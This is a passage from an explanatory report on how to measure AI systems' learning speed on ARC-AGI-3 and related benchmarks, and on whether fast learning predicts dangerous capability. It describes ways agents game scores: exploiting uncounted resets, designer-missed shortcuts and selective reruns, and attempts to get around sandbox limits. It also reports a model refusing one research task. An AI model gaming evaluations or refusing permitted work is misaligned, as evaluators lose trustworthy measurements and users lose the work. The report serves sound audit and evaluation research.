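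This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen a lot of ARC data, but it isn't evidence of lookalike training, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and any model trained on the web has probably seen them. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the familiarity was accidental or deliberate, or measure how much it raised scores.

Training dates are similarly ambiguous evidence for ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026. Zeng and colleagues list the dates at which models' training data ends. No model on their list with a date before the launch scored above 7.8% on the semi-private games. The two with later dates, Claude Opus 5 (May) and GPT-6 Astra (April), scored 30.2% and 62.7% in the Standard harness. Exposure to the public games, or to discussion of them, could explain the higher scores, but so could ordinary progress, since models with later training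 data are also newer and generally better.

Lookalike training may not count as gaming. It would make a model a faster learner if it taught the model to work out unfamiliar rules of every sort, but if it taught only the conventions of small coloured grid games, the score would rise without that improvement. Results on very different tasks can help distinguish these cases. The text games of DiG-bench appeared in August 2026, four months after Astra's training data ends. Astra, at its highest reasoning setting in the basic harness, won an average of 18 of the 21 public games. Its skill at discovering rules is therefore not confined to coloured grids, but this result doesn't show how much specialised practice contributed to its ARC-AGI-3 score.

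### What private games can and cannot rule out

A private test prevents replay, but it doesn't prevent lookalike training if the public and private tasks are of the same kind. ARC Prize therefore gave the private games of ARC-AGI-3 a broader range of mechanics than the public ones, with little overlap between the two sets, and made them require players to combine more ideas. The foundation also released much less practice material. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones.

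This strongly protects against tuning a system to the public games. When ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set, nobody could attribute the score to recordings of public games. But there are several other possible explanations for it.

The private games still share a format with the public ones, including the grid, the controls and an easy first level. A laboratory could generate thousands of games in this format with varied mechanics, and some would probably resemble the private ones. ARC Prize wants to exclude systems prepared specially for the benchmark from its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect the training data of commercial models.

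Semi-private games can also leak, because testing a commercial model means sending every screen to its developer's servers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5 because a data-retention requirement would have exposed the private tasks. Even without such a requirement, ARC Prize has to trust the developer. The best check for a leak would be to build a few new games by the same process and run each new model on them as well. A model that did much better on the old games than on equally difficult new ones would be suspect.

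Comparing public scores with private ones is a poor substitute for this check. The private games are harder by design, so a model should score lower on them even if it has never seen any of the games in either set. Stanford's dataset page *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set. This secrecy protects the test, but outsiders can't investigate much further and have to rely on the foundation's own auditing.

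### Keeping the better run

AI systems often get very different scores when they play the same game twice, so rerunning the bad games and keeping the better results raises the average. The two DreamTeam runs described earlier each average about 70% over the games r11l and sb26, but keeping the better result for each game gives an average of 91%. Scores on these games varied unusually widely, so the effect over a whole benchmark would normally be smaller. In Berman's test, Opus 5 scored 96.2% with one attempt per game and 99.3% with two, though it had little room left to improve.

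Schema's first release, in July 2026, used a selective rule of this kind and stated it openly. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every public game, reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. They did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol at its extra-high and maximum reasoning settings. Their later paper reports each configuration separately:

| Models in Schema | First configuration alone | Stronger configuration alone | Fallback rule, July release |
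|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, then Fable 5 | 86.1% | 99.2% | 98.98% |
| Sol at extra high, then at maximum | 91.8% | 96.7% | 95.35% |

The fallback scores were slightly lower than those of the stronger configurations on their own, so the rule didn't exaggerate what Schema could do with its best model. But it made the result hard to interpret, because 98.98% was not the score of any one model. In the later paper's game-by-game results, Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on six games. Applying the rule by replacing those scores with Fable 5's raises the average from 86.1% to 96.8%, which shows how much the rule can hide. Fable 5's greater ability presumably accounts for most of that rise, but the rule also retries only the games that went badly, so it keeps high scores that came from luck.

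Selection can also happen by accident. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, points out that an agent usually takes longer on a game when it is struggling. Restarting interrupted runs would therefore discard low scores more often than high ones. Suppose that half of an agent's runs take 4 hours and score 90%, half take 12 hours and score 30%, and the software has a 3% chance of crashing each hour. The true average is 60%. About 89% of the high-scoring runs finish, but only 69% of the low-scoring ones do, so restarting every crashed run until one finishes raises the reported average to about 64%.

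An agent can also game the score by starting over, if the rules for counting resets allow it. According to *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), restarting a level during a game of ARC-AGI-3 counts as one action, but the reset that begins a new game isn't counted. An agent that could abandon a game and keep its notes could use the first game to explore and then submit a near-perfect second one. To prevent this, the evaluator has to allow only one game or count the actions in all of them.

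Evaluators can prevent selective reruns by deciding in advance how many runs to do, which failures justify a restart, and how to combine the results. *When the harness decides success* (2026), a study of how software affects ARC-AGI-3 scores, counts one run for each game and configuration. It froze its rules beforehand and identifies the runs that fall under a later amendment. Averaging several runs per game would be better, since the result of a single run depends a lot on chance. Best-of-two scores are useful to someone who can make two attempts, as long as they are labeled as best-of-two and the action count includes both attempts.

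### Shortcuts that the designers missed

A level may have a much shorter solution than its designers intended. In the earlier example of a 2-action exploit on a level with a baseline of 20, the uncapped level score was 100, or 10,000%. If that level were the last of six, it would carry 6/21 of the weight in its game. Its contribution to the average over 55 games would be

$$\frac{1}{55}\times\frac{6}{21}\times 100\approx 0.52$$

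or 52 percentage points from a single level. RHAE's cap of 1.15 reduces this to 0.6 points.

The cap limits how much an exploit can distort the average, but the agent still gets full marks for a level whose intended puzzle it may never have understood. A very low action count is a reason to watch the recording, but it isn't proof of an exploit. In Schema, Claude Fable 5 used fewer actions than the human baseline on 163 of the 183 public levels. In the game m0r0, the four configurations of Schema needed 221 to 278 actions, compared with a human baseline of 1,107. They may all have found a route that the designers overlooked, or people may have wasted many moves. ARC Prize's estimates of the fewest possible actions are a better test, because an agent that needs fewer than the estimated minimum has done something the designers didn't anticipate.

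Designers should look for shortcuts before release. ARC Prize uses a program that explores each level and maps its possible states, treating two routes that lead to the same state as one. The foundation uses this map to estimate how often random play would win, and it aims for no more than once in 10,000 tries. It allows a higher rate for tutorials, such as the first level of ls20, which random play wins once in 355 tries. When the program can explore a level completely, the map also gives the shortest solution, which a designer can compare with the intended one. Most levels are too large to explore completely, so human testers and strong AI agents still need to look for exploits. If one turns up after release, the designer should fix the level, give the game a new version number and rerun the systems already on the leaderboard.

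### Audit checks

Someone who has to decide whether to trust an efficiency-weighted score can start with these checks:

- Replay the recorded actions in a clean copy of the environment, and confirm that they produce the reported score.
- Calculate every efficiency ratio without its cap, and watch the recordings of runs that beat the known minimum.
- For simulated robots, check that no path crosses a wall, and repeat a sample of episodes on a real robot.
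- Compare the average score with the score that the average action count would earn. A large gap suggests gambling.
- Confirm that the system had no internet access and no notes from earlier attempts, and read the log for attempts to get around these limits.
- Find out when the model's training data ends and whether its developer trained it on similar tasks, then test it on a few newly made ones.
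- Ask for the rules on reruns, with the date on which the testers fixed them, and for the results of every run, including those that crashed.

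## Checking that the score measures learning

Suppose agents A and B each take 40 actions on a level that someone who knows the game could finish in 12. The evaluator then gives the rules to fresh copies of both agents and has them play the same level. A's copy needs 15 actions and B's needs 35. A therefore spent about 25 of its 40 actions on learning the level and 3 on imperfect planning, while B spent about 5 on learning and 23 on poor planning. B learned faster, but they get the same score if only actions are counted.

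The split is rough, because one move can test a guess and make progress at the same time. A player's prior knowledge and how well it reads the screen also affect the count. An evaluator can measure the effect of each by changing it and keeping the rest fixed.

### What players know before the first move

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, did this for people's prior knowledge. They built a game in which a character must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then made versions that hid or changed familiar cues but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version once. The players knew they should finish quickly, but not what the goal was.

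| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with disguised space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
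| As with plain blocks, and decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. The agent needed about 4 million key presses to solve the smaller game, where people had needed about 3,000. Hiding what objects meant, which things were objects, or where the character could walk made no significant difference to the agent. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, perhaps because its type of neural network has a built-in bias toward visual similarity. Most of the human slowdown therefore seems to come from being unable to use prior knowledge.

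This was only one game, and the 20-minute figure is uncertain. So many people gave up on that version that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could solve it only by memorising it.

ARC-AGI-3 removes some of the same cues. It bans letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and it names each game with a four-character code that reveals nothing about it. But it keeps basic notions such as objects, which helped players in the 2018 experiment more than knowing what particular objects meant. Players took 2.5 minutes longer when objects were shown as plain blocks, and another 3.4 minutes when the game also hid which blocks were objects. The ban prevents players from benefiting from knowing what a key is for, but people still start with the knowledge that helps them most. A system without that knowledge could need many more actions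 even if it learned just as well from each one.

An evaluator can measure how much a system relies on such cues by redrawing the games. The rules stay the same, but the colours change, decoys appear, or the arrow keys swap functions. If the action count jumps, the system was relying on the old cues. People have to play the redrawn games too, since they will also slow down. (In the 2018 experiment, reversing the arrow keys raised their average time to about 3 minutes.)

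Redrawing doesn't help if the rules themselves are familiar. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) call for suites of games whose underlying structure is new and keeps changing, so players have to build their understanding during the test.

### Exploring on a budget

Prior knowledge can also make people explore too little. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues put a princess in plain sight and hid rewards elsewhere. The 30 people who played it assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The people would still have scored better on a count of actions, because they took fewer.

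Anderson and colleagues suggested a design that lets robots explore without a penalty. Before the graded episode, the robot may wander through the building until it has travelled a set distance, and it may use whatever it remembers. The evaluator repeats the test with different budgets, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres, and plots the later score against the budget. Two robots might produce these invented results:

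| Robot | SPL with no exploration | After 500 m | After 1,000 m | After 2,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Robot A is the better choice for a building it will enter once, and robot B is better for one where it will work for months. A test without exploration would rank A first and would not show that B learns much more from looking around. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the robot may have learned nothing or may have had little left to learn.

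The curve depends both on where a robot chooses to go and on what it learns there. Anderson and colleagues also describe tests in which every robot gets the same recording of someone else's tour. If B did better than A after exploring on its own but no better after the recording, its advantage would probably be in choosing where to look. They suggest measuring exploration directly as well, by the share of a building that a robot covers within a distance limit. Coverage doesn't measure memory, though, since a robot could visit every room and remember nothing about them.

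The same design would work for games without instructions. The evaluator could allow uncounted moves equal to half, one or two times the human baseline, reset the game, and then count the actions the agent needs to win. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) used a similar two-part test, in which people and five reasoning models first interacted with an environment and then did tasks based on it. The paper also tested a program that had the environment's true rules, as a reference point.

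Comparing a player's results with and without the rules shows how much of its difficulty comes from learning them. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and programs had ten lives to solve each of ten new games. The median person solved nine games, and a program built to choose informative experiments solved all ten. When the program knew the rules from the start, it solved most games in its first life, so when it started without them, it must have used its extra lives mainly to learn them.

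People also differ a lot in how they explore. In one game, players had to try combinations of objects. About a quarter of the people tested them systematically and were roughly as efficient as the program, while 40% made very little progress, so an average or median would describe neither group.

A benchmark may not require clever exploration. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) sorts the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by how an agent could solve them, and concludes that simple heuristics could solve all of them. If so, a good result on those games doesn't show that an agent explores intelligently. Those heuristics might take many actions, however, so the games could still reveal wasteful exploration. Running a simple explorer with the same action limit would show how much of a system's score requires more than simple exploration.

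The paper's own test of exploration is unhelpful because the version of its agent without exploration never took an action. That version couldn't start planning until it had a hypothesis. The agent, which used a very small language model, scored 53% on five public games with exploration and 0% without it.

### Playing the same game again

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) separate learning from execution by having agents win each level twice in a row before they move on. They call the actions up to the first win *discovery* and the actions in a later win *execution*. They tested eight open language models on simple grid games that 32 people had learned while in a brain scanner.

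Most of the models' discovery counts were close to those of people. The models' later wins took more actions, with medians of 45 to 88, compared with 32 for people. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including its detours, even after mentioning a shorter one in their reasoning. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all.

The match on discovery is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the models' prompts included hints about how such games work. Discovery counts also cover only levels that the player won. The models won between 11% and 65% of their levels, compared with 75% for people, so the models' figures leave out more of the hard levels.

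In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) follow learning over more attempts. They wrote 20 text games with rules that players are unlikely to guess. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work doesn't. Such a rule makes prior knowledge a handicap, as the misleading pictures did in the 2018 experiment. Each agent played a game five or ten times. *Learning gain* is its average score on the last two or three attempts minus its average on the first two or three. *Learning slope* is the average rise in score per attempt, taken from a straight line fitted to the scores on all attempts.

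To check that these measures capture memory, Li and colleagues also tested agents that kept no memory between attempts. The model Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points without memory and 16.9 with a full record of its earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1 points without memory and gained 11.4 with the record. Memory clearly matters. However, an agent without memory should not get worse over repeated attempts, so Opus 5's loss means that either chance or harder later attempts can move the gain by about 5 points.

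Learning slope can also rank a fast learner below a slower one. An agent that works out a game on its first attempt and scores 90 every time has a slope of 0, while one that climbs from 10 to 90 in four equal steps has a slope of 20. Among the models that Li and colleagues tested in the same harness, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score (61.0) and Qwen 3.8 Max had the steepest slope (6.3 points per attempt). The slope is informative only alongside the average score, and preferably the first-attempt score as well.

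Repeating a game also can't distinguish a player who has learned the rules from one who has memorised a solution. In half of the games, Li and colleagues therefore changed the characters, objects or layout between attempts but kept the rules. They compared the slopes with those of agents that got the same version every time:

| Model | Slope, same version every time | Slope, new version every time |
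|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |

Of the seven models compared, Sonnet 5 improved fastest when nothing changed but second slowest when the details changed. In the workplace game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

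Li and colleagues report that the best of the 21 to 30 students on each game had an average peak score of 84.3, higher than any agent's. But the average student's peak was 43.6, lower than that of all but one of the agent setups.

ARC-AGI-3 would allow a similar test of transfer, because later levels build on earlier ones. An evaluator could start one copy of an agent on level 5 and compare it with a copy that has played levels 1 to 4. If both need the same number of actions, the agent learned nothing from the earlier levels that helped it on level 5. StochasticGoose, which wipes its memory after every level, should show no difference.

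The ARC-AGI-Arcade project provides examples of repeat play on the public games. Bedi published it in August 2026 for Agno, a company that makes software for building agents. The agent starts a *cold* run with no notes, a *warm* run with its own notes from earlier runs, and a *seeded* run with another model's notes.

| Model | Cold | With earlier notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 100%, 94.8% and 100% (warm) |
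| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.3% | 88.8% and 96.4% (seeded by GPT-5.6) |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.4% | 89.3% (seeded by GPT-5.6) |

GPT-5.6's cold score was so high that RHAE could hardly show any retention, so the action counts are more informative. The model took 9,422 actions to complete 180 levels cold, but only 7,891 and 7,189 to complete all 183 in two of its warm runs. The other warm run completed 179 levels, one fewer than the cold run, so chance matters too.

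Gemini gained more than 50 points from the notes, which suggests that its main obstacle had been not knowing the rules, but this depends on what the notes contain. Bedi argues that they convey understanding rather than stored solutions, because Gemini still got stuck on lf52, the game with the most documentation. That shows at most that the notes for lf52 lacked a full solution. Testing the notes on new levels with the same rules would be more convincing, especially since the vendor was demonstrating its own memory software.

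### Reading the screen

An agent can also waste actions because it misreads the screen. ARC Prize took the Duke harness's success on tr87 as evidence that perception did not limit leading models. But Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that perception, not planning, determines results on the benchmark.

Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in four forms. The human baseline for this level is about 10 actions.

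| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| The grid as 4,096 numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12–24 |
| A picture and a description of its structure | 12 |
| The same, and the ability to run code | 6 |

The striking contrast between numbers and pictures comes from a single trial on one easy level. On a harder level of the same game, the model ran out of actions when it had only pictures, and needed only 6 when it also had a briefing. The briefing explained what each object did and how the game worked, which is what a player is supposed to learn, so this comparison can't separate the model's ability to see the game from its ability to learn it.

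Banwait next compared nine ways of presenting the opening screens of ls20 and r11l. Grading used a 28-point answer key, but the grader knew which presentation was which. A long text listing of the grid scored 3, while a map with a short list of measured facts and guesses about each object scored 25. On 23 other games, the map-and-list method still copied the grid perfectly, but its guesses were often wrong. It identified the player's character in 6 of 14 games, and only 7 of the 29 objects it marked as clickable responded to clicks. Its high score on the first two games was partly due to guesses that happened to suit them.

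The broadest claim is that misperception explains 72% of the points lost by Sarbloh, Banwait's agent. In a run of the public games, Sarbloh lost 40.6 points, 29.3 of them on levels it never finished. Banwait attributes these 29.3 points to misperception because the agent restated its goal a median of eight times on levels where it got stuck, compared with once on levels it cleared. But an agent that saw everything correctly and couldn't work out the rules would also restate its goal repeatedly.

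This run also had the map and briefing switched off. With them on, Sarbloh completed 138 levels instead of 143, but its score rose from 59.4% to 63.5%. As Banwait acknowledges, the two runs differed in other ways too, so the gain can't be credited to perception alone. On the competition's hidden games, the score rose from 10.98 to 16.53 when Banwait added the perception software but also changed the agent's memory.

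These results make it plausible that a bad input format can waste hundreds of actions, but they don't show that perception generally matters more than planning. Tufa Labs' experience gives some support to the claim about input format. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the team found that its gains came from using images as well as text and from better base models, and that hand-made tools made the model worse.

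A proper test would give one model the same games in several formats, with repeated runs of each. The evaluator could also ask the model to list the objects and their positions before its first move, then check the answer against the game's code. If the model describes the screen correctly and still fails, the problem is something other than misreading the screen.

### What the action count adds to completion

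ARC Prize found that leading models generally either learn a game and play it about as efficiently as people do, or fail to finish it. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average.

Other systems that complete the public games also use fewer actions than people. Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness, running Claude Fable 5, used 57% as many. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than people, without having to write a program that models each game.

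The Arcade's scoreboard, which includes some unfinished runs, shows how closely the efficiency score can follow the completion rate:

| Run | Share of levels completed | RHAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, two warm runs | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cold | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, seeded | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, other warm run | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Grok 4.6, seeded | 91.8% | 89.3% |
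| Gemini 3.7 Flash, other seeded run | 91.8% | 88.8% |
| GLM-5.2, seeded | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, seeded | 66.7% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, seeded | 57.9% | 50.1% |

Ranking the runs by levels completed instead of RHAE gives the same order, except for ties and one pair of runs whose scores differ by 0.3 points. For these runs, RHAE adds almost no information beyond the completion rate. But in most of them the model had another model's notes, so they are better evidence of how the two measures relate than of learning.

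The pattern is weaker elsewhere. Banwait's run with the briefing completed fewer levels than the run without it but scored higher. Its median action count on completed levels was 68% of the human baseline, compared with 77% for the run without the briefing. *OPINE-World*'s agent completed eight games on which it lost points only for being slow. People don't always follow the pattern either. In the records released by ARC Prize, 8 of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels, and the other three got no further than level 2. In bp35, two of 14 people finished all nine levels, and seven others completed seven or eight.

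The test rules may also make the pattern look sharper than it is, because ARC Prize's cut-off at five times the human baseline can turn slow successes into failures. Researchers could find out how many slow successes are missing by running a sample of games without this limit and plotting the action ratio for every level along with the failures.

Raw action counts can still reveal differences among systems that complete every level. In the study of coding agents, a version of the agent that had to check its rules against past moves completed every level using less than half the human total of actions, while the other version used 59%. RHAE barely distinguishes the two because of its caps. It isn't clear how much of the saving came from learning the rules sooner and how much from planning better routes.

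Giving both people and AI systems a second run would help to answer this. ARC Prize's testers played each game only once, so nobody knows how many actions they would need after learning it. If people also halved their action counts on a second attempt, Astra's first run would be about as efficient as play by someone who already knew the game. That would be much stronger evidence of fast learning than beating newcomers, who had no reason to save moves.

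Evaluators could also check whether efficiency predicts anything that completion rate doesn't. They could take systems that complete about the same share of one set of games, rank them by action count, and test them on new games with different rules. If the systems that used fewer actions complete more of the new games, action count adds information about learning. If they don't, completion rate is enough for that purpose, and action count mainly shows how efficiently a system plays games it has already understood.

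## Testing whether fast learning tracks dangerous capability

Small games can give early warning of *risk-relevant capabilities*, such as carrying out skilled cyberattacks or automating AI research, only if systems that learn the games quickly also tend to have or acquire those capabilities.

### Few attempts or many

Fast learning is most plausibly linked to dangerous capability where a system gets few chances to fail. Suppose a system has to fail $n$ times before it knows how to do something harmful, and somebody notices each failure with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that nobody notices any of these failures is $(1-q)^n$.

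| Chance that somebody notices each failure | Fast learner (3 failures) | Slow learner (30 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 4% |
| 1% | 97% | 74% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The fast learner is 17 times as likely to get through in the first row but has no advantage in the last. Fast learning also matters more when attempts are slow or expensive. If each attempt takes a week, the slow learner needs seven months, which gives other people time to prepare.

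Where attempts are cheap and private, it matters more whether any of them works. A system that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. An evaluator who allowed one attempt and reported the 2% would badly understate the danger. (A system that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from repetition, so the evaluator has to run the extra attempts to find out.)

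Learning speed also matters because a fast learner might pick up skills after release that developers didn't think to test for. A test on unfamiliar games resembles that situation more closely than a test of existing skills does.

But a system can sometimes practise a conspicuous task in private first by using a copy of it, much as the agent in Schema tried out plans in its own program of a game. Having a good copy then matters more than learning quickly from the real task.

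Many dangerous skills may not require much new learning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate any field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field provides an exact way to check answers. If that is right, a model could become dangerous in a well-documented field with clear feedback without getting any better at unfamiliar games. The games would not detect this because their designers deliberately excluded such knowledge.

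### What the companies' thresholds measure

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) notes that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as an important capability to track. Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which has two conditions, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

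In a securities filing in November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. (Cotra works there but didn't work on the report and has seen only the redacted version.)

Google DeepMind has separate levels for automating machine-learning research and for accelerating it. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind would report reaching either level by late 2027.

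Anthropic's threshold concerns AI's effect on the pace of research. Many copies of a slow learner might double that pace, as might a few copies of a fast one, so a learning score can't show whether a company has crossed the threshold. The score could still be useful as an early warning, because people can observe the doubling only after AI is capable of causing it.

Argon scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with its provider's memory features, yet Google lists neither research level as reached. Google is grading its own model, and the levels may be far above anything the games test, but a near-perfect game score evidently doesn't imply that a model has reached them.

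### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on software and research tasks gives no credit for learning quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task that the model would complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. The human time serves only to measure difficulty. METR runs each model on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then fits this curve to its successes and failures:

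$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 should succeed about 40% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 1.2 hours.

The formula leaves out the AI system's own time and number of steps, although METR finds that agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that succeeds on its fiftieth idea gets the same score as one that succeeds on its first, provided it stays within the time and token limits. This is the right choice when failed attempts do little harm and stay private, but when mistakes do serious harm, the number of failed attempts matters too.

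The horizon grew quickly until the tasks could no longer measure it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved most of the tasks and few were long enough to challenge it. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its original suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

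The human times have some of the same problems as the baselines for games. METR averages only the people who completed a task, just as ARC Prize takes the median of the players who finished a level. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%. The trend changed less than the individual figures, with the doubling time shifting by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

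Equal ratios of human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI systems either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but climbed steadily after that. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

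In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the gap between tasks that a program can grade and tasks that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

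When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon of any model METR had measured and the best official score on the benchmark's games, 0.50%. Someone who knew only the game score could not have guessed that the model would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person most of a working day.

### A proof and a score of 7.8%

GPT-5.6 Sol is an even clearer case. OpenAI reports that it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. The conjecture is that if no single link's removal would cut off part of a network, the network has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Sol had already produced this result when it scored 7.8% on the semi-private games.

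The harness explains part of the low score, since it discarded the model's reasoning between moves. Even without that problem, the score would be a poor guide to mathematical ability. An action count measures how much a system needs to interact with an environment that gives feedback only when it acts. A mathematician can discard many bad ideas without penalty and can check a finished proof, so Sol's success at mathematics shows what a system can do with plenty of private thinking.

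OpenAI also points to a result closer to the games. Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data ended. It played in OpenAI's coding software, with better memory than the official ARC-AGI-3 harness allowed. Sol presumably knew a lot about the first Slay the Spire, but it could at least play a new game well under different conditions.

These cases show that a low score on an unfamiliar game, in a restrictive harness, is no reason to skip tests for dangerous capabilities. The scores may still be useful for prediction, because a measure can miss some capable systems and be right on average.

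### Efficiency in research itself

Jaffe and Sherburn used TasteVal, a set of eight machine-learning research tasks, to measure efficiency directly in a field that matters for risk. The tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test, the Researcher, proposes experiments and interprets the results but may not write or run the code. A second model, the Coder, carries out each experiment on a single graphics processor. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so that the tested model's programming skill doesn't determine the result.

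Each attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The Researcher's experiments count toward processor time but its thinking doesn't, just as ARC-AGI-3 counts moves but not thinking.

The 24 human experts worked under the same limits, with the same Coder and no help from AI in designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn first paid them to read about their task's field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts tried each task, and the best result became the reference. With 24 people spread over eight tasks, each reference is the best result from about three people, so a model can beat it without being better than all 24.

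The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. Suppose the expert's final result after 40 hours scores 1, and the model reaches the same score after 20 hours. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2, regardless of its final score. A second measure, the *performance multiplier*, compares only the final scores. If the model finishes with a score of 1.5, its performance multiplier is 1.5.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 4.8 had 0.84, and o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, had 0.07. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the processor, while an expert's cost $9,123. (Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the tasks. On the other seven alone, its multiplier is 2.25.)

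So a current model can learn from costly experiments faster than a good human researcher, at least on these tasks. This gives the first half of the argument about risk some empirical support, but it doesn't show that how quickly a model learns unfamiliar games would have predicted the result.

#### Two measures, two rates of progress

How fast the models appear to be improving depends heavily on the measure. The compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

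These trends can be consistent, because a slightly better researcher saves a lot of computing when extra experiments bring small gains. Doubling every 14.6 months means a rise of about 15% in three months. Suppose that doubling the processor time improves an expert-level result by about 15%. A model whose final result is 15% better than the expert's would then have reached the expert's result halfway through its budget, which gives it a compute multiplier of 2.

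A laboratory whose work is limited by a shortage of processors should look at the multiplier. The final result is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a system can reach a dangerous level at all and expects its operator to pay for as many experiments as it takes.

#### How far the result carries

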